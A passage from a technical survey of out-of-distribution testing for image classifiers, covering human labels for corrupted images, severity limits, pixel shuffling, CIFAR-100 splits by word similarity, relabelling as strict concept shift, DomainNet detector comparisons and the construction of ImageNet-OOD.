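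Wrong source labels can also harm training. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) asked ten people to label 500 digits altered by the same program, and took the most common answer for each. They then retrained a digit classifier on altered digits. Its accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9% with source labels, but only to 95.0% with the people's labels. Source labels did much less harm to a second classifier that had already learned to withstand ordinary adversarial examples, lowering its accuracy from 96.2% to 92.0%.

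All these digits came from a deliberate search for another class, so the figures don't measure how often fog or a dirty lens would have the same effect. They do rule out accepting every image whose pixels have changed by less than some limit. Tramèr and colleagues show two altered versions of a photograph of a goldfinch, one with a pineapple in place of the bird and the other with faint random noise over the picture. Both are equally far from the original by a standard measure of pixel distance. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that a distance measure that always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

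Ordinary damage can at least make an image look more like another class. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) gives examples from CIFAR-10 and MNIST. As the contrast drops, a dog's fur and snout fade and it comes to resemble a black cat. Random specks close the gaps in a "5" until it looks like an "8". Both readings are plausible, and readers can check them against the pictures.

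The rates in that paper are harder to interpret, because four classifiers did the labelling. Across 45 combinations of corruption and severity on CIFAR-10, their answers differed from the source labels between 8.3% and 75.0% of the time. Some of this disagreement existed before the images were corrupted. For mild frost the rate was 10.1%, but it fell to 2.8% when the researchers kept only the photographs that all four classifiers had labelled correctly before corruption. The errors were also concentrated in particular classes. The classifiers often answered "frog" for images with heavy noise and "cat" for blurred ones, whereas a person would presumably not call a truck a frog because the image was noisy. High disagreement may therefore reflect the classifiers' weaknesses more than a change in what the images show, and only human observers can settle whether it does.

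### What people can still recognize

Several teams have asked people to label damaged photographs from ImageNet. *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (Dodge and Karam, 2017) used strong blur and random noise. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) was by far the largest study, with damage that ranged continuously from none to total. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduced six highly artificial distortions, such as mosaics made of other pictures, because the training data for today's models already contains ordinary blur and noise.

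| Study | Observers | Time per image | Answers offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge and Karam | 15 online, one later removed | About 6 seconds (median on clean images) | 10 dog breeds |
| Shen and colleagues | 7,718 online | 0.2 seconds | 16 broad classes |
| Li and colleagues | 19 in a laboratory | 2.5 seconds, plus 2 to answer | 16 broad classes |

In a trial run by Dodge and Karam, people could still name the breed under noise with a standard deviation of 100, where pixel values normally run from 0 to 255, so the researchers extended the noise range to 200. Observers averaged 92.9% accuracy on undamaged photographs. They lost accuracy faster under blur than under noise, while the neural networks in the study did the opposite. People also did better than all three networks on damaged photographs, even after the researchers had trained the networks on the same kind of damage.

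Their procedure somewhat inflates human accuracy on mildly damaged images. Each person saw the most damaged version of a photograph first. A correct answer also counted for all the milder versions, and after a wrong answer the person saw a milder version later. Someone guessing at random among ten breeds would score 10% at the worst of the five levels but about 41% at the mildest, after five chances to be right. The networks went through the same procedure, so the comparison is fair, but the figures don't measure the share of images that still show their class.

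Shen and colleagues collected about 70,000 answers on damaged photographs and 50,000 on undamaged ones. They placed all 14 types of damage on one scale, using a formula that estimates how much visual information an alteration has removed, from 0 (the original) to 1 (nothing left). Human accuracy declined slowly up to a turning point and much faster after it. The turning point was at about 0.8 for one type of noise. Its location and the steepness of the decline varied with the type of damage, although the curves for four kinds of noise were very similar to each other, as were those for five kinds of blur.

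The class stays readable over a wide range of severity and then disappears fairly abruptly, which makes this turning point a convenient severity limit. However, five fixed severity levels can easily miss it. Shen and colleagues found that the Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C covers less than half of their scale, with almost nothing below 0.5, and that its motion blur covers only a third.

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) measures the severity of a distortion by how much it lowers human accuracy. It reanalyses an existing set of human answers to distorted pictures, with 16 possible classes and four people for each of 65 combinations of distortion and strength. The analysis converts each accuracy p to ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, then subtracts the average for undistorted pictures and divides by the spread among people on those pictures.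 If people average 90% on undistorted pictures and 50% on blurred ones, the converted values are 2.2 and 0, and with a spread of 0.5 the blur scores −4.4. A noise setting with the same score is about as hard for people as the blur.

In 7 of the 65 conditions, accuracy didn't differ significantly from accuracy on undistorted pictures. In 54, including those 7, it was significantly better than guessing. In the other 47 of these, people did worse than on undistorted pictures but could still recognize something. We can't infer from average accuracy how recognizable each picture was. An accuracy of 60% could mean that six pictures in ten are clear and the rest are unrecognizable, or that every picture is ambiguous.

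Xu and colleagues also checked how often two people who both mislabeled a picture chose the same wrong label. This agreement should be high if distortion usually turned one class into another. Instead, it fell as the pictures became harder, and was lowest where people could only guess. Severe everyday damage therefore seems to make most pictures ambiguous or unreadable, and the clean switch to another class that Tramèr and colleagues engineered is probably the exception.

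These results cast doubt on the claim that artificial distortion leaves P(Y|X) unchanged. Li and colleagues describe their distortions as a covariate shift in which P(Y|X) "remains the same", but they raised the strength of each distortion until either people or a standard vision model did no better than chance. If people can still classify the hardest images and only the model fails, the description may be right. If people are guessing, it is hard to say in what sense an image labelled "chair" still shows a chair.

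### Why a model's error doesn't show that the class is gone

One argument for using damaged test sets is that people and models fail on different images, so a person may still see the dog in a noisy image that a classifier misreads. Dodge and Karam found little correlation between human and network mistakes. They show photographs that at least 90% of their observers recognized but a network got wrong, and others that the network got right but at least 90% of the observers got wrong.

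If a network's concept score falls on noisy photographs, the noise may have made the class ambiguous, as Tian and colleagues propose in their appendix. But the network may also be failing on images that any person could label. The score alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but researchers could find out from observers' labels for the same photographs.

It is less clear how different people's and models' mistakes are. Researchers often measure this with error consistency, which is 1 if two observers err on exactly the same images and 0 if their errors overlap no more than chance would predict. Xu and colleagues report that people agree with each other more than any model agrees with them. But *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) found that these estimates can be quite uncertain for any single type of corruption. It also points out that in many conditions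 people and models differ so much in accuracy that high agreement is mathematically impossible. For example, if people misclassify 5 images in 100 and a model misclassifies 60, at least 55 of the model's errors must be on images that people got right.

An image that people can't recognize may still contain enough information to identify its class. Shen and colleagues found that the three strongest of their 21 models beat people under extreme Gaussian noise, past about 0.85 on their scale, though no model matched human accuracy over the whole range. A year later, the best models in Li and colleagues' study equalled or surpassed the best human observers on the artificial distortions.

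In the one-pixel example, no person or model could achieve more than 76% accuracy from the noisy pixel. For photographs, the highest possible accuracy is unknown, and the accuracy of any person or model gives only a lower bound on it. High accuracy by either is evidence that the altered photographs still show the same class, while low accuracy by both is weaker evidence that they don't, because another person or model might do better.

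The source label matters when the goal is to identify what was in front of the camera, and it may then be reasonable to trust a model that recovers this label from an image no person can read. For building a test set of pure covariate shift, the observer label is the better guide because the images must still visibly show their class.

### Setting a severity limit

Some researchers already leave out alterations that they distrust. Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, tested models that answer questions about pictures. They excluded zoom blur and motion blur because these "may change the meaning of picture", and kept defocus blur, random noise and JPEG compression. A parked car with motion blur, for instance, could look as if it were moving. *SwordBench* (2026) drops the highest severity of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object.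 These are sensible precautions, but a check with observers can replace the guesswork:

1. Write down the classes and how broad they are, then draw a random sample of images from every class.
2. Apply each type of damage at each severity, and include undamaged images for comparison.
3. Collect labels from several people per image. Nobody should see two versions of the same picture, because a person who remembers the clear version can fill in what the damage has removed.
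4. Offer "something else" and "can't tell" as answers, and sort each image into clear, ambiguous or another class by a fixed rule, such as 70% agreement.
5. Choose the highest severity at which the share of clear images stays close to the share among undamaged ones.

The comparison with undamaged images matters because people don't agree perfectly on those either. With 100 images per severity and ten observers per image, the results for one type of blur might look like this (the numbers are invented):

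| Severity | Still clear | Ambiguous | Another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 97 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 97 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 91 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 74 | 22 | 4 |
| 5 | 41 | 51 | 8 |

If the team tolerates a loss of five images, the limit is severity 2. The margin of error on 91 out of 100 is about six images either way, so a team that wants to keep severity 3 needs a larger sample. Four hundred images would halve the margin. Severity 5 is unsuitable as an example of pure covariate shift because observers can no longer recognize the class in most of its images.

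The team should fix the limit before it runs any detector, or it may be tempted to choose the severity at which its own method looks best. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) sets the severities of six custom types of damage before evaluating any model, using standard measures of image similarity on 500 images per dataset. Similarity is no substitute for labels, as the goldfinch and the pineapple show, and the paper warns that the same severity number doesn't mean the same difficulty for different types of damage, so each type needs its own limit. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an early version of the ImageNet-C paper, also observed that fog often hides an object's class more than brightness does. They corrected for this by dividing each classifier's errors by those of an older network,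 AlexNet, which makes the scores easier to compare but doesn't measure how many of the foggy images a person could label.

Testing 15 types of damage at five severities, with 100 images per severity and ten observers per image, requires 75,000 answers, slightly more than Shen and colleagues collected on damaged photographs. Some of their types of damage produced similar curves, so fewer tests may be enough. If one type of noise can represent all four and one type of blur all five, their 14 types of damage need only seven separate tests.

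The details of the test can easily distort the limit. Shen and colleagues showed each picture for a fifth of a second to make the comparison with neural networks fairer, but there is no reason to restrict viewing time when checking labels. People who can look for as long as they like will probably recognize more, so a limit based on brief glimpses may exclude images whose class is still readable.

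Offering too few answers has the opposite effect, making the images seem more readable than they are. Dodge and Karam left out a "don't know" option because a network has to answer too. But if people recognize half of the images and guess on the rest, they will score 53% with 16 classes, 67% with three and 75% with two. A short list also hides the third outcome. If blur has made a dog look like a fox, an observer who may answer only "dog", "cat" or "horse" will probably choose "dog", and the test will record no change.

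Observers need to know the classes as well. Dodge and Karam had people study examples of each dog breed before the test and kept the examples available during it. Without that help, an answer of "can't tell" might mean only that the observer didn't know the breed.

The observers' task also matters. In *RobustSpring* (2025), a paper on measuring motion and depth, people saw a clean picture next to three damaged versions and picked the most "reasonably" damaged one. Their choices agreed 87% of the time on average. This is useful evidence that the damage looks moderate, but it doesn't show how people would label the damaged picture without the clean one beside it.

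A limit on how much an image can be altered holds only for the classes and images used in the test. Damage that leaves a dog recognizable as a dog may hide its breed. Borszukovszki and colleagues give an even narrower example, in which models are asked what is on a sheep in a photograph. The correct answer is an ear tag, but after moderate noise was added, one model answered with 95% confidence that there was nothing unusual. Noise could hide the tag and still leave the sheep recognizable.

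A severity limit for CIFAR-10-C has to come from people who have viewed its images, because they are only 32 by 32 pixels. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that results on corrupted images of that size didn't predict results on larger ones. The three human studies used ImageNet photographs, where an object usually covers far more pixels and can lose many of them before people stop recognizing it.

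## Changing the class while keeping pixel statistics

A good test set of damaged photographs changes the style and keeps the class. To test whether a detector responds to the class itself, researchers instead need images that match the training data in style but need a different label. They can rearrange the pixels of the training images, use pictures of other things from a similar source, or keep the images and change the labels, which is the only method of the three that leaves P(X) exactly as it was.

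### Shuffling the pixels

In an appendix, Tian and colleagues admit that a concept shift without any change in P(X) "seems impossible", but propose a way to produce one. If P(X) means the distribution of pixel values, without any meaningful content, then shuffling the pixels of a CIFAR-10 photograph destroys what it shows without changing P(X). They use the same reasoning to justify treating CIFAR-100 as a concept shift, so that justification also depends on whether the argument works.

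Take black-and-white images of 2 by 2 pixels and a classifier that has to distinguish vertical bars from horizontal ones.

| Image | Top row | Bottom row | Dark pixels | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left bar | dark, light | dark, light | 2 | vertical |
| Right bar | light, dark | light, dark | 2 | vertical |
| Top bar | dark, dark | light, light | 2 | horizontal |
| Bottom bar | light, light | dark, dark | 2 | horizontal |
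| Either diagonal | one dark, one light | the reverse | 2 | neither |

Every image in the table has two dark pixels and two light ones, so they all have the same pixel histogram. Swapping the top-right and bottom-left pixels turns the left bar into the top bar, which changes the class but not the histogram.

Shuffling the pixels within each image preserves the distribution of single pixel values but can change the distribution of whole images, which is what P(X) refers to in the definitions of covariate and concept shift. Suppose each of the four bars makes up 25% of the training set, and a program then shuffles the pixels of every image at random. There are six ways to place two dark pixels, and after the shuffle each has a probability of about 17%. A third of the shuffled images are diagonals, which never occurred in training. Even a crude detector could detect this shift by comparing the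 four pairs of adjacent pixels in each image, since two pairs match in every bar and none match in a diagonal.

The change is much more obvious in photographs. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, but after a shuffle they don't, so the result looks like coloured noise. A detector that flags the shuffled image may be responding to the noise rather than to the absence of a dog.

Shuffling changes P(Y|X) only if shuffled images keep their source labels. When a shuffle turns the left bar into a top bar, the source label is still "vertical", but an observer will call the image "horizontal", as they would have called any top bar before the shuffle. The shuffle has changed what the image shows, but not the rule by which the observer links images to labels. Similarly, an observer who sees a shuffled dog will say "can't tell", which was already the right answer for such an image. Under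 observer labels, a shuffled photograph is therefore closer to extreme noise than to a fox.

### One shuffle for all images, or a new one each time

A program can reorder the pixels of every image in the same way. This loses no information, because anyone who knows the order can reverse it. In Storkey's terms, it is a domain shift, x = F(x₀), where F is invertible.

A network can also learn to classify shuffled images without reversing the shuffle. *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data* (2019) applied the same shuffle to all the training and test images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A fully connected network, in which every pixel has its own weight to every unit of the first layer, did almost equally well on shuffled and ordinary digits. This makes sense because reordering the pixels only reorders the weights. A convolutional network, which passes small filters over groups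 of neighbouring pixels, reached 99.5% accuracy on ordinary digits, but learned more slowly on shuffled ones and stayed less accurate. The fully connected network outperformed it on shuffled digits throughout training.

Other researchers have trained models to find the original order. *Kaleidoscope* (2020) rearranged the rows and columns of every CIFAR-10 image by writing each index in binary and reading it backwards, which sends row 1 (00001) to row 16 (10000). Its model learns a reordering and passes the result to a standard convolutional classifier. *Blind Recovery of Latent Domains via Unsupervised Symmetry Discovery* (Efe and Ozakin, 2026) uses no labels. Its method looks for an arrangement in which the statistics are the same at every position and related values lie close together. It recovered shuffled MNIST digits, and even digits whose individual bits had been scrambled, though the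 result could be mirrored. The source label can therefore still be recovered from images that a person would not label.

Shuffling the pixels of each image in a new random order destroys far more information. If nobody records the order, only the histogram survives, because two images with the same pixel values are equally likely to produce any given shuffled version. On the bars, any classifier can then only guess. Photographs keep a little information about their class, since a mostly blue picture is more likely to have been a ship than a frog.

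Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 images shuffled in both ways, and the networks still fitted the training labels. The networks could also fit labels to images of random noise, so this result doesn't show that much information about the classes survived the shuffling.

Shuffling each image separately is still useful as a control. A detector that relies only on an image's pixel histogram will give the original and its shuffled version the same score, so its AUROC on the two sets is exactly 50%. Any other AUROC means the detector uses the arrangement of the pixels, but not necessarily that it recognizes classes, because it could separate the two sets just by counting how many neighbouring pixels match.

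### Another dataset from the same source

The usual approach is to use a second dataset with different classes but similar pixel statistics. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, Tian and colleagues use CIFAR-100. They support this choice with histograms of pixel values, which are very similar for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but very different for SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. They suggest that the similarity comes from how the data were collected. This is plausible because, as Krizhevsky explains, both CIFAR datasets are labelled subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images.

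A matching histogram is weak evidence of matching style, though. A second set of images, half entirely dark and half entirely light, would have the same pooled histogram as the four bars, because 50% of all pixels are dark in both sets. But a detector that counted the dark pixels in each image would catch every image from the second set. A histogram pooled over thousands of photographs can hide similar differences.

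CIFAR-100 probably differs from CIFAR-10 in more than its classes. All ten CIFAR-10 classes are animals or vehicles. By Krizhevsky's grouping, 45 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes are neither, counting people separately from animals. They include flowers, trees, furniture and electrical devices. Wardrobes and telephones are mostly found indoors, so a detector may flag a wardrobe because of the wall behind it. Images of clouds or plains also differ, because they have no central object with a background around it.

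One way to look for such leaks is to train a simple model to tell the two datasets apart using a few summaries of each image, such as brightness, sharpness, border colour and the similarity of neighbouring pixels. If it succeeds, a detector could be doing the same, but if it fails, there may still be a leak in something the summaries left out.

### Grading new classes by word similarity

A pickup truck is a much smaller departure from CIFAR-10 than a sunflower, so treating all of CIFAR-100 as one concept shift throws away information. Tian and colleagues therefore divided it into ten groups, which they call CIFAR100 Splits. The construction uses only the names of the classes and never looks at the pictures:

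1. Represent each class name by its GloVe vector, a list of 300 numbers. GloVe derives these from the company each word keeps in a large body of text, here Wikipedia from 2014 and a news archive, so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors.
2. Compare each CIFAR-100 name with all ten CIFAR-10 names by the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.
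3. Keep only the largest of the ten values. A class then counts as close if it is close to any one CIFAR-10 class.
4. Rank the 100 classes by this value and cut the ranking into ten groups of ten.

| Group | Average similarity | Some of its classes |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (closest) | 24.96 | pickup, bus, squirrel, sea |
| 8 | 21.99 | leopard, rabbit, lizard, orchid |
| 7 | 20.18 | lion, bicycle, train, mountain |
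| 6 | 17.79 | wolf, shark, boy, road |
| 5 | 16.26 | tiger, tank, man, girl |
| 4 | 14.64 | hamster, skunk, cup, oak |
| 3 | 12.65 | fox, woman, castle, can |
| 2 | 10.18 | streetcar, seal, rose, keyboard |
| 1 | 8.95 | ray, tulip, plate, skyscraper |
| 0 (furthest) | 7.50 | sunflower, plain, wardrobe, lawnmower |

The closest and furthest groups look roughly right, but many of the placements in between don't. Foxes look much like dogs, yet "fox" is in group 3 with castles and beds, probably because news text often uses "Fox" for a broadcaster. "Bus" is in the closest group, while "streetcar" is in the third furthest. "Man" is two groups closer to the CIFAR-10 classes than "woman", which can hardly reflect how the photographs look.

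Some of this comes from words with several meanings, because GloVe has only one vector per spelling. In CIFAR-100 a ray is a fish, a plain is a landscape and a can is a food container, but the text GloVe was trained on mostly uses "can" as a verb and "plain" as an adjective. Shortening "pickup truck" to "pickup" also dropped "truck", the word that links the class most directly to CIFAR-10. Using a database that arranges words by meaning, such as WordNet, helps only if somebody checks the result. When *Semantic Depth Matters* (2025) looked up the CIFAR-100 names in WordNet, "plate" came back as the home plate in baseball and had to be corrected by hand.

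The inner product adds a distortion because it depends on a vector's length as well as its direction. If one word's vector pointed the same way as another's but was twice as long, its similarity to "truck" would be twice as high. Dividing by the lengths would remove this distortion, but not the problem of double meanings.

Even a perfect measure of how close two classes are in meaning would only partly predict how alike they look. Brust and Denzler (2018), in *Not just a matter of semantics*, tested this connection on CIFAR-100. They compared every pair of classes using five measures of meaning based on WordNet and five measures of visual similarity, ranging from plain pixel differences to how often trained networks confused the two classes. Meaning and appearance were related, even after accounting for the fact that different classes look different. But there were clear mismatches, such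 as orchids and sunflowers, which are close in meaning because both are flowers but look quite different. CIFAR100 Splits puts these two flowers in groups 8 and 0, so the GloVe ranking also disagrees with WordNet.

Replacing word similarity with visual similarity wouldn't settle the order either. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, the five measures of meaning in Brust and Denzler's study had an average agreement of 0.89, while the five visual measures averaged only 0.17. The measures of meaning agree partly because they all rely on the same WordNet hierarchy. The low agreement among the visual measures suggests that a ranking by appearance would depend heavily on the measure chosen.

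Tian and colleagues support their groups by reporting that detection gets easier towards the distant end, which is true overall but not at every step. But style may also change along this scale. Nine of the ten classes in group 9 are animals or vehicles, and the other is the sea. By Krizhevsky's grouping, half of the classes in group 0 are household objects and only the lawnmower is a vehicle. A detector that responded to indoor backgrounds would therefore also do better on group 0. The splits are good enough for comparing the two ends of the scale, but small differences between neighbouring groups shouldn't be given much weight.

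### The same images with new labels

Relabelling avoids all these leaks, because the training and test images can be identical. This can be done with CIFAR-100, where each image has a fine label, such as "bear", and a coarse one, in this case "large carnivores". Below the list of classes, Krizhevsky remarks that bears aren't really carnivores. Moving bears to "large omnivores and herbivores" would change the correct coarse label for 600 of the 60,000 images without changing any pixels. A classifier that had labelled every bear in the test set "large carnivores" would lose one percentage point of accuracy, since 100 of the 10,000 test images show bears.

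A harsher version permutes the labels. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier is 95% accurate on every class, and someone swaps the names "cat" and "dog" in the test labels. The classifier still gets 7,600 of the 8,000 test images in the other classes right. Of the 2,000 cat and dog images, it is now right only where it used to mistake one for the other, which happened on at most 100 images. Accuracy therefore falls to between 76% and 77%. Anyone who knows about the swap can restore the old accuracy by exchanging the two names in the classifier's output.

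Random labels follow no rule, and they allow the size of the shift to vary smoothly. Zhang and colleagues replaced each CIFAR-10 label, with probability p, by a class drawn at random from all ten. One draw in ten picks the original label, so a label stays the same with probability 1 − 0.9p. If we relabel the test set this way, the 95% classifier scores 52.5% at p = 0.5 and 10% at p = 1, while P(X) stays the same.

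Zhang and colleagues applied the method to training labels to find out why large networks generalize. One of their networks matched all 50,000 random labels in the CIFAR-10 training set, then scored 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing would give. With the true labels and the same settings, it scored 85.75%. On ImageNet, a larger network matched 95.2% of over a million random labels. Discussing these experiments, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that with random labels "there is nothing to learn". High training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the labels follow from the images. Test accuracy does reveal the problem, but measuring it requires correct labels for the test images.

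Real changes of rule are seldom random. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift*, give the examples of a factory that changes the tolerance for a defective part and of biologists who split one species into several. Their test collection, EvoShift-Bench, imitates such revisions with existing sets of photographs, including ImageNet, wildlife and birds. Each image keeps a detailed annotation that never changes, and a rule turns that annotation into the current label. To create a shift, the researchers change the rule:

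- A split replaces "vehicle" with "car" and "truck".
- A merger combines huskies and malamutes into "northern dog".
- A boundary revision keeps the names of the classes but changes which features decide between them. For this the researchers use the bird photographs, which come with 312 attributes such as wing colour and bill shape.
- A mixed shift changes the rule and the style together, for instance by also moving from photographs to sketches.

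This is a more realistic source of strict concept shift than random labels, and it records exactly which images a revision affects. The accuracy figures in the same paper are less dependable. Overall accuracy must lie between the accuracy on images whose label changed and the accuracy on the rest, as Lamaakal and colleagues prove. Yet in a test with five successive revisions, they report an overall accuracy of 88.7% after the first revision, which is below both the 89.2% and the 93.5% they report for the two groups.

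### Why unlabelled images can't reveal a new rule

Suppose a detector examines any number of unlabelled images and then either raises an alarm or doesn't. Let a be the probability of an alarm under the old labelling rule. The detector doesn't use labels, so a depends only on the distribution of the images, P(X). If the labelling rule changes but P(X) doesn't, the probability of an alarm is still a.

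The rate of correct alarms therefore equals the rate of false ones. If a change and no change are equally likely beforehand, the detector's probability of being wrong is

½ × a + ½ × (1 − a) = ½

The a cancels out, so neither a better detector nor more images can beat chance. This is true at every threshold, so the AUROC is exactly 50%.

Lamaakal and colleagues prove this result, including for randomized detectors. The images needn't be independent, as long as the whole sequence has the same distribution under both rules. When the two possibilities aren't equally likely, the best strategy is to guess the likelier one every time. If a company changes its labelling policy in one month out of ten, an operator who sees only images can do no better than to assume every month that nothing has changed, and be wrong 10% of the time.

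With the terrier in front of the garden camera, the class changed while the pixel statistics stayed the same. An operator could have counted silhouettes for years without noticing, because the share of small ones never changed.

The limit also applies to scores from inside a network. After training, the feature vector, logits and probabilities depend only on the image. Tian and colleagues' concept score uses the predicted class, not the true label, so it can't respond to a strict concept shift, although they introduce it as a measure of change in P(Y|X). It can respond to foxes because they also change P(X).

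When P(X) does change, we can calculate how reliably the change can be detected. Let d be half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities of every possible image. The lowest possible error rate is ½ × (1 − d). For the randomly shuffled bars, d is 1/3, so the best detector errs a third of the time on a single image. It flags diagonals, which catches a third of the shuffled images and raises no false alarms. Ten shuffled images include at least one diagonal 98% of the time, so a detector that sees all ten rarely misses the shuffle. With relabelled images, d is zero for any number of images.

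| Method | What stays fixed | What it isolates | What leaks through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling pixels, same order for every image | The pixel values of each image and all information about its source label | Dependence on the arrangement of the pixels | The images look like noise, and a model can learn or undo the order |
| Shuffling pixels, new order for each image | The pixel values of each image | Whatever a detector uses beyond the histogram | The images look like noise, and their colours still hint at the source label |
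| Another dataset (CIFAR-100 for CIFAR-10) | Image size, original collection and, roughly, the pooled histogram | New classes, approximately | Backgrounds, composition and new classes that nearly match old ones, such as pickups |
| Same images, new labels | All of P(X) | Strict concept shift | Nothing, so a detector without labels stays at 50% AUROC |

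## Testing detectors on images that vary in style and class separately

A test set that isolates one kind of shift shows whether a detector responds to it. Researchers arrange test sets in a grid, with style on one axis and class on the other, to compare a detector's responses to the two kinds of shift or to see how it responds when both occur together.

### The DomainNet grid

DomainNet is a collection of pictures in 345 classes, each in several styles, including photographs ("real"), sketches, infographics and quick line drawings. In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) split the classes into two halves, A and B, and trained a classifier only on the photographs from A.

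| | Photographs | Sketches |
|---|---|---|
| Classes used in training (A) | real-A: no shift | sketch-A: new style |
| Other classes (B) | real-B: new class | sketch-B: both |

They compared four detectors, none of which used OOD images in advance. MSP uses the classifier's highest probability as its score. ODIN divides the logits by a large constant before the softmax and nudges the pixels to raise the score, which tends to rise more for ID images. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, allowing for their normal spread. DeConf-C, which the team proposed, requires a retrained network whose last layer compares the direction of the feature vector with that of each class's weights.

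| Test set | What is new | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | DeConf-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| real-B | class | 75.1 | 69.9 | 53.6 | 69.8 |
| sketch-A | style | 75.5 | 80.7 | 59.5 | 84.5 |
| sketch-B | both | 81.8 | 85.7 | 60.4 | 89.1 |
| infograph-A | style | 79.6 | 82.7 | 81.5 | 89.0 |
| infograph-B | both | 82.1 | 85.3 | 80.9 | 90.9 |
| quickdraw-A | style | 78.8 | 96.4 | 67.4 | 96.9 |
| quickdraw-B | both | 80.5 | 96.9 | 66.1 | 97.4 |

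The numbers are AUROCs in percent, measured against ordinary photographs from half A. Hsu and colleagues conclude that a new class is the hardest shift to detect, a new style is easier, and both together are easiest. DeConf-C and ODIN follow this order clearly. For MSP, new classes and sketches of known classes are almost equally hard to detect (75.1% and 75.5%). The Mahalanobis detector departs from this order for infographics and quick drawings, where adding new classes slightly lowers its AUROC.

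The grid also shows that DeConf-C's advantage over MSP comes entirely from restyled images. Averaged over the seven rows, DeConf-C scores 88% and MSP 79%. But on real-B, the only set where the class is new and the style is not, MSP beats DeConf-C by five points. A test that mixed style and class would have hidden this difference.

Even the best result on real-B is poor in practice. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary photographs, no detector rejected more than 15.4% of the new-class photographs. At the same setting, DeConf-C rejected 83% of the quick drawings of known classes.

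Out-of-distribution (OOD) test sets are usually divided into "near" and "far." *COOkeD* (2025) describes near-OOD sets as differing from the training data only in class, and far-OOD sets as differing in style too, which makes them easier to detect. A high score on a far-OOD set may therefore be weak evidence that a detector can recognize new classes.

### How far the order of difficulty holds

*Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning for Open Set Recognition* (2021) repeated the grid with clip art and quick drawings and found the same order. Its three methods scored between 72% and 75% on real-B.

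However, Hsu and colleagues split the classes by their position in the list, regardless of meaning, so a class in half B may be closely related to one in half A. A different split could make new classes easier to detect. In *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification*, Techapanurak and Okatani (2021) likewise expect a new class to be harder to detect the more it resembles the learned ones.

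Detection also depends on the network's earlier training. In one experiment, Techapanurak and Okatani trained a classifier on 20 dog breeds and tested it on five others. MSP's AUROC was 61% for a network trained from scratch and 89% for one pretrained on ImageNet. ImageNet includes 118 dog breeds, and the researchers deliberately kept those that overlapped with the five "new" ones. A pretrained network may therefore have already been trained on a class that is missing from the classifier's labels.

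The training labels determine which differences between images count as class and which as style, so they also affect what a detector treats as a new class. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) trained classifiers on DomainNet to name either the object or the style. When the test images showed new objects, detectors averaged about 70% AUROC with the object classifiers and about 50% with the style classifiers. Training a network to separate sketches from photographs does little to make it keep information about the objects they show.

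### Contaminated test sets

For classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, the larger ImageNet-21K is an obvious source of new classes, because both were collected the same way. But its classes overlap, so test sets built from it can include known classes by mistake. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) gives several examples. The test set ImageNet-O contains "pastry dough", although "dough" is an ImageNet-1K class. Another test set contains "basin", whose images are often indistinguishable from those of the known class "lakeside".

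Test sets from other sources have similar problems. One contains a species of agaric, a type of mushroom, even though "agaric" is a known class. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) verified that one picture appears both in ImageNet and in Places, a collection of scenes that researchers often use as OOD data. The paper doesn't estimate how common such duplicates are.

A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose a share c of the supposedly new images really shows known classes, and the detector scores them like any other known image. It will then do no better than chance on that share, so

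measured AUROC = (1 − c) × true AUROC + c × 50%

Contamination lowers the measured AUROC of good detectors most. If c is 20%, a detector with a true AUROC of 90% appears to have 82%, and one with 70% appears to have 66%. The gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 16, and even a perfect detector can't exceed 90%.

Some researchers avoid it by choosing images by hand from outside ImageNet, as in the test set OpenImage-O. But images from a different source may also differ in style, and a detector can then succeed without responding to the class.

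### Building ImageNet-OOD

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky wanted new classes from the original source without the overlap. They started from the processed version of ImageNet-21K and narrowed it down:

1. They removed all ImageNet-1K classes, together with every broader or narrower category in WordNet. "Frozen dessert" had to go because its images may show ice cream, a known class.
2. They removed the categories under "organism", because WordNet's links between living things are unreliable. "Herbivore" contains pictures of cattle, for instance, but WordNet doesn't connect the two. This left 5,074 candidates.
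3. They compared candidates with known classes by eye. Checking every pair would have taken over five million comparisons, so they considered only classes with the same direct parent, such as "oven" and "microwave". That left 13,831 pairs, from which they chose 1,000 clearly distinct classes.
4. They removed classes that a classifier might reasonably place under a broader version of a known one, such as a cat when the classifier knows only dogs and vehicles.
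5. They inspected the 1,000 images closest to ImageNet-1K by a network's features, and dropped look-alikes. "Aqualung" went at this stage because nearly all its pictures show a scuba diver, which is a known class.

The selection took 20 hours and a final review took six. The result has 31,807 images in 637 classes, from fried eggs to capacitors.

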